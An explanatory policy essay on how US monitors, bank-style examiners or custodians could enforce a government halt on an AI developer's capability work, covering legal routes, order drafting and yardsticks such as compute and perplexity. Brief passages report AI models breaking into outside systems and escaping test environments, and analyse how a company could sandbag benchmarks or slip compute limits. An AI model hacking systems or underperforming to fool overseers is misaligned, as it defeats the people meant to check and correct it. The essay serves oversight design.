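# Monitors and resident supervisors as an alternative to taking over an AI developer

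## What monitors, resident examiners and custodians can each do

When a government or a court orders a company to stop doing something, someone has to keep checking that it has stopped. Regulators and judges have faced this problem with banks, polluters and firms that paid bribes. They would face it again if a government ordered an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, a company that builds systems like ChatGPT or Claude, to stop making its models more capable. Under such a halt order, researchers would still come to work, data centres would still run, and customers would still use the existing models, so someone would have to make sure the halted work did not resume.

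The government could take the company over by appointing a custodian, or it could leave the owners in charge and place an outsider, either a monitor or a resident examiner, inside the company to check that managers follow the order. All three roles exist in American practice. They differ in how many of three powers they hold: the power to see what the company is doing, to give it orders, and to run it.

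### Seeing, ordering and running

A monitor is an outsider whom a court or government agency places in an organisation to observe, test and report on its compliance with an order or agreement, without running it. A monitorship is this arrangement or the period it lasts. A resident examiner is a government bank supervisor whom an agency assigns continuously to one bank, often with a desk inside it. A custodian takes charge of an organisation and may be a receiver, who takes control in place of its managers, or a conservator or trustee, who has similar control under another law. Full custody is a custodian's control of the whole organisation.

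| | See | Give orders | Run the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Yes, within the scope of the order or agreement | No: recommends, and reports a refusal | No |
| Resident examiner | Yes, broadly and continuously | Yes, through the agency | No |
| Custodian | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monitor can make recommendations but can't give orders, which is easy to overlook because companies often do what monitors ask. The US Justice Department's basic guidance on this is a 2008 memo by Craig Morford, then its acting deputy attorney general, which Delery attached to *Statement of Principles for Selection of Corporate Monitors in Civil Settlements* (2016). Under the memo, the monitor is not an employee or agent of either the company or the government, and the company's directors remain responsible for its conduct. If the company rejects a recommendation, the monitor or the company (or both) should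 tell the government and report the company's reasons. Prosecutors may consider the refusal when they decide whether the company met its obligations under the agreement.

Suppose a monitor at a halted AI developer finds ten thousand chips running a job that nobody can explain. The monitor recommends shutting it down, but the company replies that the job serves customers and declines. Under Morford's rules, the monitor's next step is to report the refusal to the government, and the job keeps running in the meantime. To end the job immediately, the monitor would need stop authority, the power to block an action directly, which a monitor has only if the order or agreement grants it.

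Some AI developers have already given independent assessors, called embedded evaluators, access to their internal systems, staff and documents. An embedded evaluator may see as much as a monitor would, but a developer that granted this access voluntarily can withdraw it.

Examiners can use the powers of the agency they work for. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes bank supervision as the model for AI and identifies its two elements as a right to gather information and the discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, evaluate a new product before it goes on sale and require changes if they object to what they find. Wills proposes that a legislature bar AI developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. The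 supervisors could then delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. The developer's managers would still make the decisions that supervisors left to them, as a bank's managers do.

Wills concedes that so much discretion carries risks. Supervisors can grow deferential to an industry that pays far better than the government does, they can use their powers arbitrarily, and their access to company secrets makes them a target for hackers.

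A custodian replaces an organization's leaders, so it doesn't need their cooperation. American courts treat this as a last resort. The Vera Institute's *Everything You Need to Know about Consent Decrees*, which covers police departments and jails, describes courts handing control of a department to another party only in extreme cases, after repeated failures to comply.

A person's title doesn't reliably show which powers they hold. Delery counts as a monitor anyone whose job is to check compliance with a civil settlement, even if the settlement calls them a "trustee" or "auditor", while Morford excludes from the 2008 guidance any third party who acts as a receiver or trustee. A trustee may therefore hold one of the three powers or all of them, and only the document that creates the post determines which.

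### The documents that create a monitor

Most monitors in American corporate cases are appointed under a deferred prosecution agreement, a plea agreement or a consent decree. Which of the three is used determines who picks the monitor, who reads the monitor's reports and who can punish a breach.

In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge against the company and later drop it if the company keeps agreed terms. Prosecutors came to favour these deals partly because a conviction can destroy a firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, when thousands of people lost their jobs. A judge is involved mainly because the Speedy Trial Act gives the government 70 days to bring a charged defendant to trial, and prosecutors need the judge's approval to pause that clock while the company demonstrates good conduct under a written agreement.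 If prosecutors never file the charge, the deal is a non-prosecution agreement and usually no judge sees it.

Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), the company pays the monitor, but prosecutors control the appointment. Under the current rules of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the company nominates three to five candidates and prosecutors recommend one (Galeotti, 2025, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*). The monitor reports to both the prosecutors and the company. If the company breaks the terms of the agreement, prosecutors can take the original charge to trial.

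Judges have little to do with this, according to *Corporate Crime* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO questioned 12 judges who had handled deferred prosecution agreements. Nine had held no hearing on the agreement or its terms. Ten had no part in choosing the monitor, and ten received no information from the monitor while the agreement ran. Ten dismissed the charges at the end on word from prosecutors or the monitor, and reported no check of their own. The sample is small and old, and GAO warned against generalising from it. Still, the pattern follows from the statute, which requires the judge to approve a pause in the prosecution and specifies no further role.

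Prosecutors seldom punished a breach, either. Among 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made between 1993 and 2009, GAO knew of one case in which prosecutors took a company to court for violating its agreement and two in which they extended the agreement. A Justice Department official took the low number as a sign that companies reform, but it would also be low if prosecutors missed or forgave breaches. The department had no measures at the time for determining which explanation was right.

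The one real attraction of a DPA for a halt order is that prosecutors can punish a company for breaching a duty even if no further crime follows. Ordinary criminal law generally applies only after a company commits a crime that does harm. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, argue that these agreements turn prosecutors into "firm-specific quasi-regulators". An agreement can impose a duty on a single company after an alleged crime, and prosecutors can then enforce that duty. A halt order needs the same power because a forbidden training run may hurt nobody on the day it starts.

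Arlen and Kahan would nonetheless use the tool sparingly. They think it is justified only when managers gain personally from tolerating wrongdoing or from weak internal policing, because such managers cannot be trusted to police themselves. In those cases, they want either to assign precise duties to specific people or to transfer the policing to someone outside management, such as a monitor. A halted AI developer probably meets their condition, because its managers are likely to hold shares whose value depends heavily on the next model.

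A plea agreement is harsher because the company pleads guilty and accepts terms, often as conditions of probation. Siemens and Volkswagen both took on monitors after guilty pleas. The Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Process* (2023), a policy for its environmental prosecutors, shows how large a role a plea can give the judge. Prosecutors must write the monitor into the plea agreement or the judgment as a condition of probation, not into a separate agreement with the company. Either the court selects the monitor from the company's nominees, subject to a government veto, or the government selects the monitor and the court approves. The monitor reports regularly to the court and the government, and must tell both promptly if the company denies access to information or staff. A judge who finds a breach can tighten the conditions of probation, extend it, or revoke it and resentence the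 company.

The way monitors are selected varies even within the Justice Department. According to *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025), the division's lawyers sometimes choose the monitor themselves and sometimes only recommend a name to the court or its probation office.

A consent decree is the settlement of a civil suit, entered as a court order. Lehman and Phelps, in *Consent Decree*, add that the defendant agrees to act without admitting fault and that the court keeps jurisdiction to make sure the settlement is followed. The decree often names the monitor, as the City of Minneapolis' *Consent decree explained* notes of settlements over policing, and the monitoring team reports to the court and the community. In the Justice Department's civil cases, according to Delery, the other side usually proposes candidates, and the department then selects one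 or recommends one to the judge. Breaching the decree is contempt, or disobedience of a court order, which a judge can punish with fines, jail or stronger control. Because the judge can impose stronger control, the decree is the only one of the three documents that can lead directly from monitoring to custody.

A monitor is "court-appointed" if a judge selects or approves them under a plea or a decree. News reports tend to use the term for every monitor, including those under deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), where it doesn't fit. Bloom's *Building Trust from Day One* describes a DPA monitor as someone the government appoints and oversees and the company pays. The Justice Department also treats the two separately, excluding cases with court-appointed monitors from its *Monitor Selection Policy* for US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district.

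The distinction affects how long a halt would last. A judge with continuing jurisdiction can at least ask why monitoring should end. A monitor who answers to prosecutors stays only as long as they remain interested, and their interest has been falling. Galeotti told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's expense and interference with lawful business, and to do without one wherever another regulator can provide enough oversight. In March 2026 the department announced a policy for all its criminal cases. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the policy rules out monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate.

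Existing guidance is also a poor fit for a halt. Morford suggests that a company may not need a monitor once it has stopped operating in the area where the crime occurred. That makes sense for a firm that has sold its corrupt foreign subsidiary. An AI developer under a halt order has also stopped operating, in a sense, but it still owns everything it would need to start again.

### What an AI developer could restart

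A model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these weights. A program feeds the model text, images or problems, measures how far its output is from what the developer wants, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers call this computing work compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

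The developer's product is a file, which for a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each is two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copying it over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes under half an hour, and whoever has the copy can run the model or train it further.

Developers usually keep training a model after its original run, using worked examples or rewarding it for solving problems. This further training can make the model markedly more capable, often with far less compute than the original run took. A rule against large new runs would not cover it. Sending the researchers home would not stop it either, because AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments, now do part of the research at leading developers. These agents use the same kinds of chip that answer customers' questions, so a busy data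 centre doesn't show whether research is continuing.

### Four tests

Four criteria help compare ways of overseeing an AI developer: cost, intrusiveness, how soon anyone notices a breach, and who can then act.

The outsiders charge fees and disrupt the company's work. Companies have complained about monitors' bills for years, and Galeotti now requires a cap on hourly rates and a budget that prosecutors approve. A monitorship can still be much less expensive and disruptive than custody, where the government or its appointee is responsible for an entire business.

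Intrusiveness is how much lawful activity outsiders see or disturb. Morford wanted a monitor's duties to be no broader than the risk of repeated misconduct required. At an AI developer, intrusiveness is also a security concern, because each additional person with access to the model weights is another way someone could steal them.

Ordinary monitorships look slow to give notice of problems. One monitor in the GAO study filed quarterly reports, and Galeotti requires the company, the monitor and the government to meet at least twice a year. Those intervals suit repairing an anti-bribery programme, but an AI developer could complete a round of further training between two reports and copy the result elsewhere within hours.

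Finally, monitors, examiners and receivers differ in their power to act on what they find. Morford listed the circumstances in which a monitor should report new misconduct directly to the government rather than to the company, including a risk to public safety and the involvement of senior management. A secret training run could easily involve both. But after the monitor reports it, prosecutors must still decide what to do and may have to persuade a judge. An examiner's agency can issue an order itself, within the limits of its statute. A receiver who finds those ten thousand unexplained chips can have them switched off without asking anyone else to act, but is also responsible for meeting the payroll, keeping the customers' service running and guarding the weights.

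## Finding the legal power to place a monitor in an AI company

Training a more capable model is legal in the United States. A government therefore needs a legal basis other than the training itself to make a developer stop and to place a monitor in the company to verify that it has. The government can charge the company with a crime and settle the case, sue the company, rely on a statute that puts AI developers under supervision, or get the company to agree.

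| Route | Trigger | Who appoints | Likely wait before anyone is on site | Sanction for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge, settled by DPA or plea | A past crime | Prosecutors under a DPA; the court or prosecutors under a plea | One to several years | Trial on the original charge, or tougher probation |
| Civil suit, ended by decree or judgment | A past or imminent breach of civil law | The judge, usually from names the parties propose | Days in an emergency, otherwise many months or years | Contempt |
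| Supervision statute or licence | The company does the work that the statute covers | The agency, from its own staff | Days, once the law and the staff exist | An agency order, a fine or loss of the licence |
| Consent | The company's agreement | Usually the company | Weeks to months | None, unless the agreement creates one |

The waits are rough estimates. The first two routes both require a violation of an existing law, and the terms of the settlement must have some relation to that violation.

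### Charging the company with a crime

The most likely charge against an AI developer at the moment is probably hacking. Several developers have admitted that their models broke into, or strayed into, other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four such cases involving Anthropic's Claude models and mentions similar disclosures by Meta and OpenAI. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. But a company is liable for what its employees do, and since a model isn't an employee, prosecutors would probably have to show that people at the developer knew what the model was doing and let it continue.

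If they could show it and the company pleaded guilty, federal law would let a judge add only those probation conditions that reasonably relate to the offence and the purposes of sentencing, and that restrict the company no more than necessary. A judge could easily justify keeping the developer's agents off the open internet and having a monitor check compliance. A ban on training any stronger model would be harder to defend. Prosecutors could argue that a company that can't contain its present agents shouldn't build better ones. A judge might accept that for a while, but probation for a felony can't last longer than five years.

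A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is more flexible because no statute limits its terms. The Justice Department's guidance ties a monitor's duties to the misconduct, but the department can change that guidance. A company that fears a conviction may also agree to terms that go well beyond the charge, and judges have very little power to object.

The leading case is *United States v. Fokker Services*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC decided in April 2016. Fokker, a Dutch aerospace company, told the American government in 2010 that it had broken US sanctions in its dealings with Iran, Sudan and Burma. In 2014 prosecutors filed a charge together with an 18-month deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), under which Fokker would pay $21 million. They needed the trial judge, Richard Leon, to pause the speedy-trial clock, but he refused. He thought the deal was grossly lenient,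 partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals and had not required an independent monitor.

Prosecutors and Fokker both appealed and won. The appeals court held that the executive branch decides whom to charge and whether to hold a charge back. A judge may check that a DPA is really meant to let the company demonstrate good conduct, and isn't a trick for evading the time limit, but may not reject it for being too soft. The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view in 2017, in a case about the bank HSBC. The trial judge had claimed a continuing power to oversee the bank's DPA and had ordered the release of an edited version of the monitor's report. The appeals court reversed the order and held that the judge had no authority to supervise the agreement without some sign of misconduct by the government.

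Under these rulings, a halt created through a DPA would be easy to set up but also to abandon. A judge who thought a training ban had little to do with the hacking charge would struggle to strike it out. Judges also couldn't require a monitor if prosecutors left one out, and would have little ground for keeping the case alive if a new attorney general wanted to drop it. Werle's *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* proposes a statute that would let judges review the substance of these settlements.

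Werle mainly discusses a different weakness, which is that prosecutors can't credibly threaten companies that matter too much to the economy. Werle imagines a bank that expects to make $500 million from an illegal line of business, with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. A fine would have to reach $5 billion to cancel the expected profit. If the bank's managers believe the government won't fine it more than $2 billion, for fear of causing a financial crisis, the expected fine is only $200 million and the crime still has an expected profit of $300 million.

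A large AI developer could make the same calculation, and its next model may be worth far more than $500 million. Werle thinks prosecutors should be readier to impose a monitor on such a firm, since fines alone won't deter it. That seems right, but a company will fear the reports of a monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement only as much as it fears the trial that might follow, and it may doubt that the government would ever risk convicting it.

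This route is probably too slow for an urgent halt. Fokker's proposed deal came four years after its confession, and Volkswagen's monitor was named about nineteen months after regulators publicly accused the company.

### Suing the company

Civil courts can move faster. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, follow it with an injunction that lasts until trial, and appoint an outsider, whom the federal rules call a master, to check that the company obeys. The plaintiff still has to name a law that the company has broken or is about to break.

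California's SB 53, signed in 2025, may come closest to providing the legal power to place a monitor in an AI company. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promised to stop training at some level of capability, training past that level would be a violation.

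This is a weak basis for a halt, though. The statute provides for a penalty but doesn't mention an order to stop, and $1 million is trivial beside the cost of a large training run. The company also writes the promise itself, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that developers can revise their safety commitments at will. A careful company would therefore loosen its framework before starting the run.

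In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, may give the plaintiff more than a trial could have. The decree must resolve a real dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the complaint, and further the purposes of the law behind the suit. A complaint about agents that escaped their test environments might therefore support a decree that stops the company from training more capable agents until an outsider confirms that it can contain them, but it would be much weaker support for a permanent ban.

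Once entered, a decree would also be harder to abandon than a DPA, because the judge keeps jurisdiction over it.

### Putting the industry under supervision

Bank examiners can enter a bank without accusing it of wrongdoing, because its charter subjects it to continuing supervision. A halt at an AI company would fit far more naturally into a system like this than into a settlement, since the worry is about what the company might do next.

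No such system exists for AI developers. By ARI's count, three states have passed laws about safety frameworks. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers to publish a framework and an account of each model's capabilities and risks. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit. This is the closest state law comes to having an outsider check a developer's behaviour, but an audit can't catch a training run that starts after it ends.

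Meanwhile, the federal government has improvised. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts both episodes and reports that the government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. ARI describes the administration more broadly as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

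These episodes show that the US government can get a model switched off quickly without a new law, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop training. Export controls cover sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. They can ruin a global product launch and could badly disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but a training run by American staff in an American data centre involves no export. Officials also published no criteria and appointed no monitor, so an outsider could not have told whether the companies were complying or why the restrictions ended.

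Even a proper supervision statute would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant if the owner refused entry. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in 2015 the court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A legislature that wants resident examiners at AI developers would be safer making their access a condition of a licence, or giving the company a quick hearing before a judge when it objects to a demand.

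### Getting the company to agree

Governments have mostly relied on companies' consent, because it requires neither a violation nor a statute. In 2023 seven developers made safety pledges at the White House, including some that called for outside oversight. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies can also submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, an arrangement that *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes as voluntary.

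The current pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term the president has told federal agencies to use for AI.) According to Mascellino, it commits the companies to four layers of control: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal duty for now, though the companies accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

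The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

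An auditor under the accord could be at work in January, sooner than almost any court could appoint a monitor. But the company hires the auditor, who checks whether safety controls work. The accord has no provision for stopping training, and if a company missed every deadline, under the accord the government could only complain.

Consent is a stronger basis for placing a monitor when the official seeking it already has legal power over the company. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises how charities use their assets, so OpenAI needed to satisfy him when it wanted to restructure. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation, followed by concessions from OpenAI on safety, the use of charitable assets and staying in California.

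OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, the right to observe the for-profit company's board meetings. The committee can already ask the company to delay a model's release until it has reduced the model's risks. California therefore obtained a kind of observer near the top of an AI developer without proving a violation. However, Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and doesn't report to the state. The method also works only once, and only on a company that has charitable assets and badly wants to restructure. Bonta has no comparable leverage over Anthropic or Google.

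### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

The fullest recent proposal for turning pledges into law is an outline that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November 2026. It would bind Anthropic, among other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down rather than pausing. He still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

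It lists five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in some detail:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or begin to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block both public releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
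- Embedded evaluators would get access to each company's safety work.
- A speed limit would guard against AI systems improving themselves without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to develop the next; AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives Amodei's figure as 60 to 90 days.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

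The most important power in Amodei's outline is the power to block internal training, which would in principle let an agency refuse a training run before it began. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would not let the government block training or even releases. It would require a government evaluation before release, but a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that such a check would constrain developers only in proportion to the evaluating agency's capacity.

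*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry has come to steer its regulator. The suspicion about Amodei is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day.

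Sacks has a point about who is drafting the rules. In October Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company that expects regulation would naturally want a high threshold. But a power to block training falls hardest on the companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic. A law can also exempt small firms. ARI's version would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a single model.

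For a halt order, the more worrying kind of capture would be in the wording of the threshold. If the law demands proof that a particular model would cause a billion dollars of damage, the government can't test the model and produce that proof until the training it wanted to prevent has finished.

### Halting a developer in December 2026

If the federal government decided this month that one developer had to halt its main line of research, and wanted a monitor on site by the new year, it would have no straightforward legal way to do both. A criminal case would take too long. An emergency civil order could arrive in time, but only if government lawyers could identify a violation serious enough to justify the halt. No statute provides for resident supervisors at AI developers. The remaining option is consent, but a company has little reason to agree to a halt while its competitors continue.

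The best available approach is probably to combine two of the routes. Officials would use whatever pressure they had, such as export controls or government contracts, to get the company to sign a settlement. They would then file the settlement and a civil complaint on the same day, as government lawyers often do in antitrust cases, and ask a judge to enter the settlement as a decree. The judge could then enforce it through contempt and continue to oversee the case, which pressure alone would not allow. The complaint would still have to allege a real violation, and the halt would have to be reasonably closely related to it. An agent's break-in might be enough for one developer, but officials would have no violation to allege against a developer with a clean record.

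A statute could remove that difficulty by making it unlawful to conduct specified training without permission or to continue it after an order to stop. The violation would then be the conduct the government cares about. The law would need to cover further training and internal use as well as new models. It would also need to let the agency act on a reasonable forecast of danger, for the reason just given about untested models.

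ARI's plan has the most developed version of an emergency order. Named senior officials could halt development, internal use or release at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a fixed period during an expedited hearing. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a sensible design for a sudden threat, and the quick hearing addresses the complaint about arbitrary, unexplained decisions. It would be much less suitable for a two-year halt, because evidence of imminent harm weakens as the halt succeeds. A longer order needs a different test for renewal, perhaps whether the company has shown that it could resume safely.

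The statute would also have to place people inside AI companies before any emergency. ARI proposes a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The team's examiners would have to report imminent dangers immediately. Hiring them may be difficult. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress will let civil servants earn that much. Thomas would prefer a private body, supervised by the government and paid for by the industry, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Another argument for a private body is that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and could end a halt that depends on one agency's director by dismissing the director. Requiring a judge's approval to lift a halt would offer some protection whichever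 body did the supervising.

Congress could make things worse by overriding state AI laws before federal rules are ready to replace them. OpenAI's blueprint would write the state laws into federal law and then override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the override could take effect years before the federal tests and assessors exist, leaving no working rules in the meantime. The override would also remove SB 53, one of the few laws under which anyone could sue today.

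Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any bill they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and Cohen thinks such a bipartisan majority is possible but unlikely.

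## Writing a halt order that an outsider can check

A judge can hold a company in contempt only for disobeying an order that clearly stated what it forbade. The federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order to "stop making your models more capable" would probably fail that requirement, and it would also give a monitor nothing to measure. A usable halt order has to name specific activities and set limits that an outsider can check.

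### What to forbid and what to allow

Large new training runs are the obvious thing to ban. The order needs a compute limit, since developers routinely train small models for purposes such as spam filtering, and it needs a rule about what counts as one run. Without that rule, a company could train for three weeks, save the weights and continue under another project name. It could also move much of the compute out of the run by having an existing model write the training text for a new one. The simplest rule is to add up all the compute used since the order took effect on a model, on its earlier versions and on generating its training data.

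Further training of finished models is harder to ban because the company needs some of it. If users discover a phrase that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon, the company usually fixes this by training the model on examples of refusing. The same engineers could use the same chips to make the model better at mathematics by giving it problems and rewarding right answers. An exception for security fixes could require the company to register each fix beforehand and use only a small amount of compute. The monitor would test the model before and after, and if its scores in mathematics or programming had clearly risen, the company would have to go back to the old weights.

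Research on better training methods is the hardest activity to police. Many experiments need only a small model and a few chips, and some of the work needs only a whiteboard. An order can forbid the experiments and the writing of new training code, but researchers will still have ideas. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would limit research on training methods as well as training runs. They worry that if a limit covered only the runs, unused improvements would pile up. Someone could then steal them, or the company could use them all at once when the limit ended or when it chose to break the limit.

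The research ban also has to cover AI agents, since they already do some of the work. It is easier to block agents' access to the weights, the training code and the research chips than to ban agents by job description. A ban by job description won't work, because an agent assigned to fix the billing system can also write training code. Developers already collect some of the data that a monitor would want. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. But such figures can be hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration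 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Finally, the order has to stop the company from moving the work elsewhere. An injunction binds a company's employees and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey, so the company couldn't transfer a research team to a friendly start-up. But a researcher who resigns can join a competitor, and California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid it. The order should require an inventory of model weights on the first day, including copies held by cloud companies that serve the model to their own customers, and ban new copies without the monitor's approval. It should also cover idle chips. A halted developer may have tens of thousands, and leasing them to a rival would move the training to another company.

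Customers could keep using the existing models, but with a limit. A model can often give better answers if it works longer on each question, with no change to its weights. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most AI laws assume progress comes from larger training runs, while developers were turning to longer reasoning instead. An order that froze only the weights would let a company multiply the computing used for each answer, so the order could also cap that computing at the level customers had on the day it was issued.

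Some safety research should also continue, partly because the company may need it to show that it can resume safely. Much of this work involves training models, for example to see whether a model that has learned to deceive can unlearn it. Nobody can cleanly separate this work from ordinary research. The order could require a short description of each project, a compute budget and an agreement to delete the resulting weights.

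With this many exceptions, the order should list what the company's chips may do and forbid everything else. The monitor from the first section, who found ten thousand chips running an unexplained job, would then not have to prove that the job was training, because running any unregistered job would breach the order.

### Choosing a yardstick

Regulators have capped banks' total assets, a figure banks already report. Nobody has an equally good number for an AI model's capability. The candidates are the compute used in training, scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

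Compute is the easiest to check, because it depends on physical chips and a monitor can estimate it during a run. But better methods get more from the same compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the amount at which several existing and proposed AI rules begin to apply. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June.

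backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes further training, and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than was assumed, smaller, unwatched clusters could produce one. A commenter on the post notes that "most" still allows Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Either way, a halt order with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would permit much of what it was meant to stop. A monitor inside one company has an easier task than a treaty inspector, because the monitor can watch all of that company's chips, not only the largest clusters.

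Benchmarks come closer to what the government cares about. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single index, whose top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were given different tests. Anthropic uses a version of the index internally, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of its method, notes that models and tests are placed on the same scale, so readers can see which tests fall below a model's level.

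But a halted company would have a reason to do badly on these tests. It could train a model to fail certain questions, or show the monitor a weaker version. The monitor also can't run benchmarks on a model that doesn't exist yet. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* finds that researchers can forecast a larger model's accuracy at predicting text much more reliably than its benchmark scores. With a limit based on benchmarks, the monitor might therefore discover a breach only after the company had the better model.

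### The perplexity debate

Perplexity has had the most attention in recent weeks because OpenAI wants rival developers to use it as a shared limit. In the initial stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. To measure perplexity, engineers show the model text that it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

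loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* | earlier tokens), and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, as if the model had gone from choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step to 2.1.

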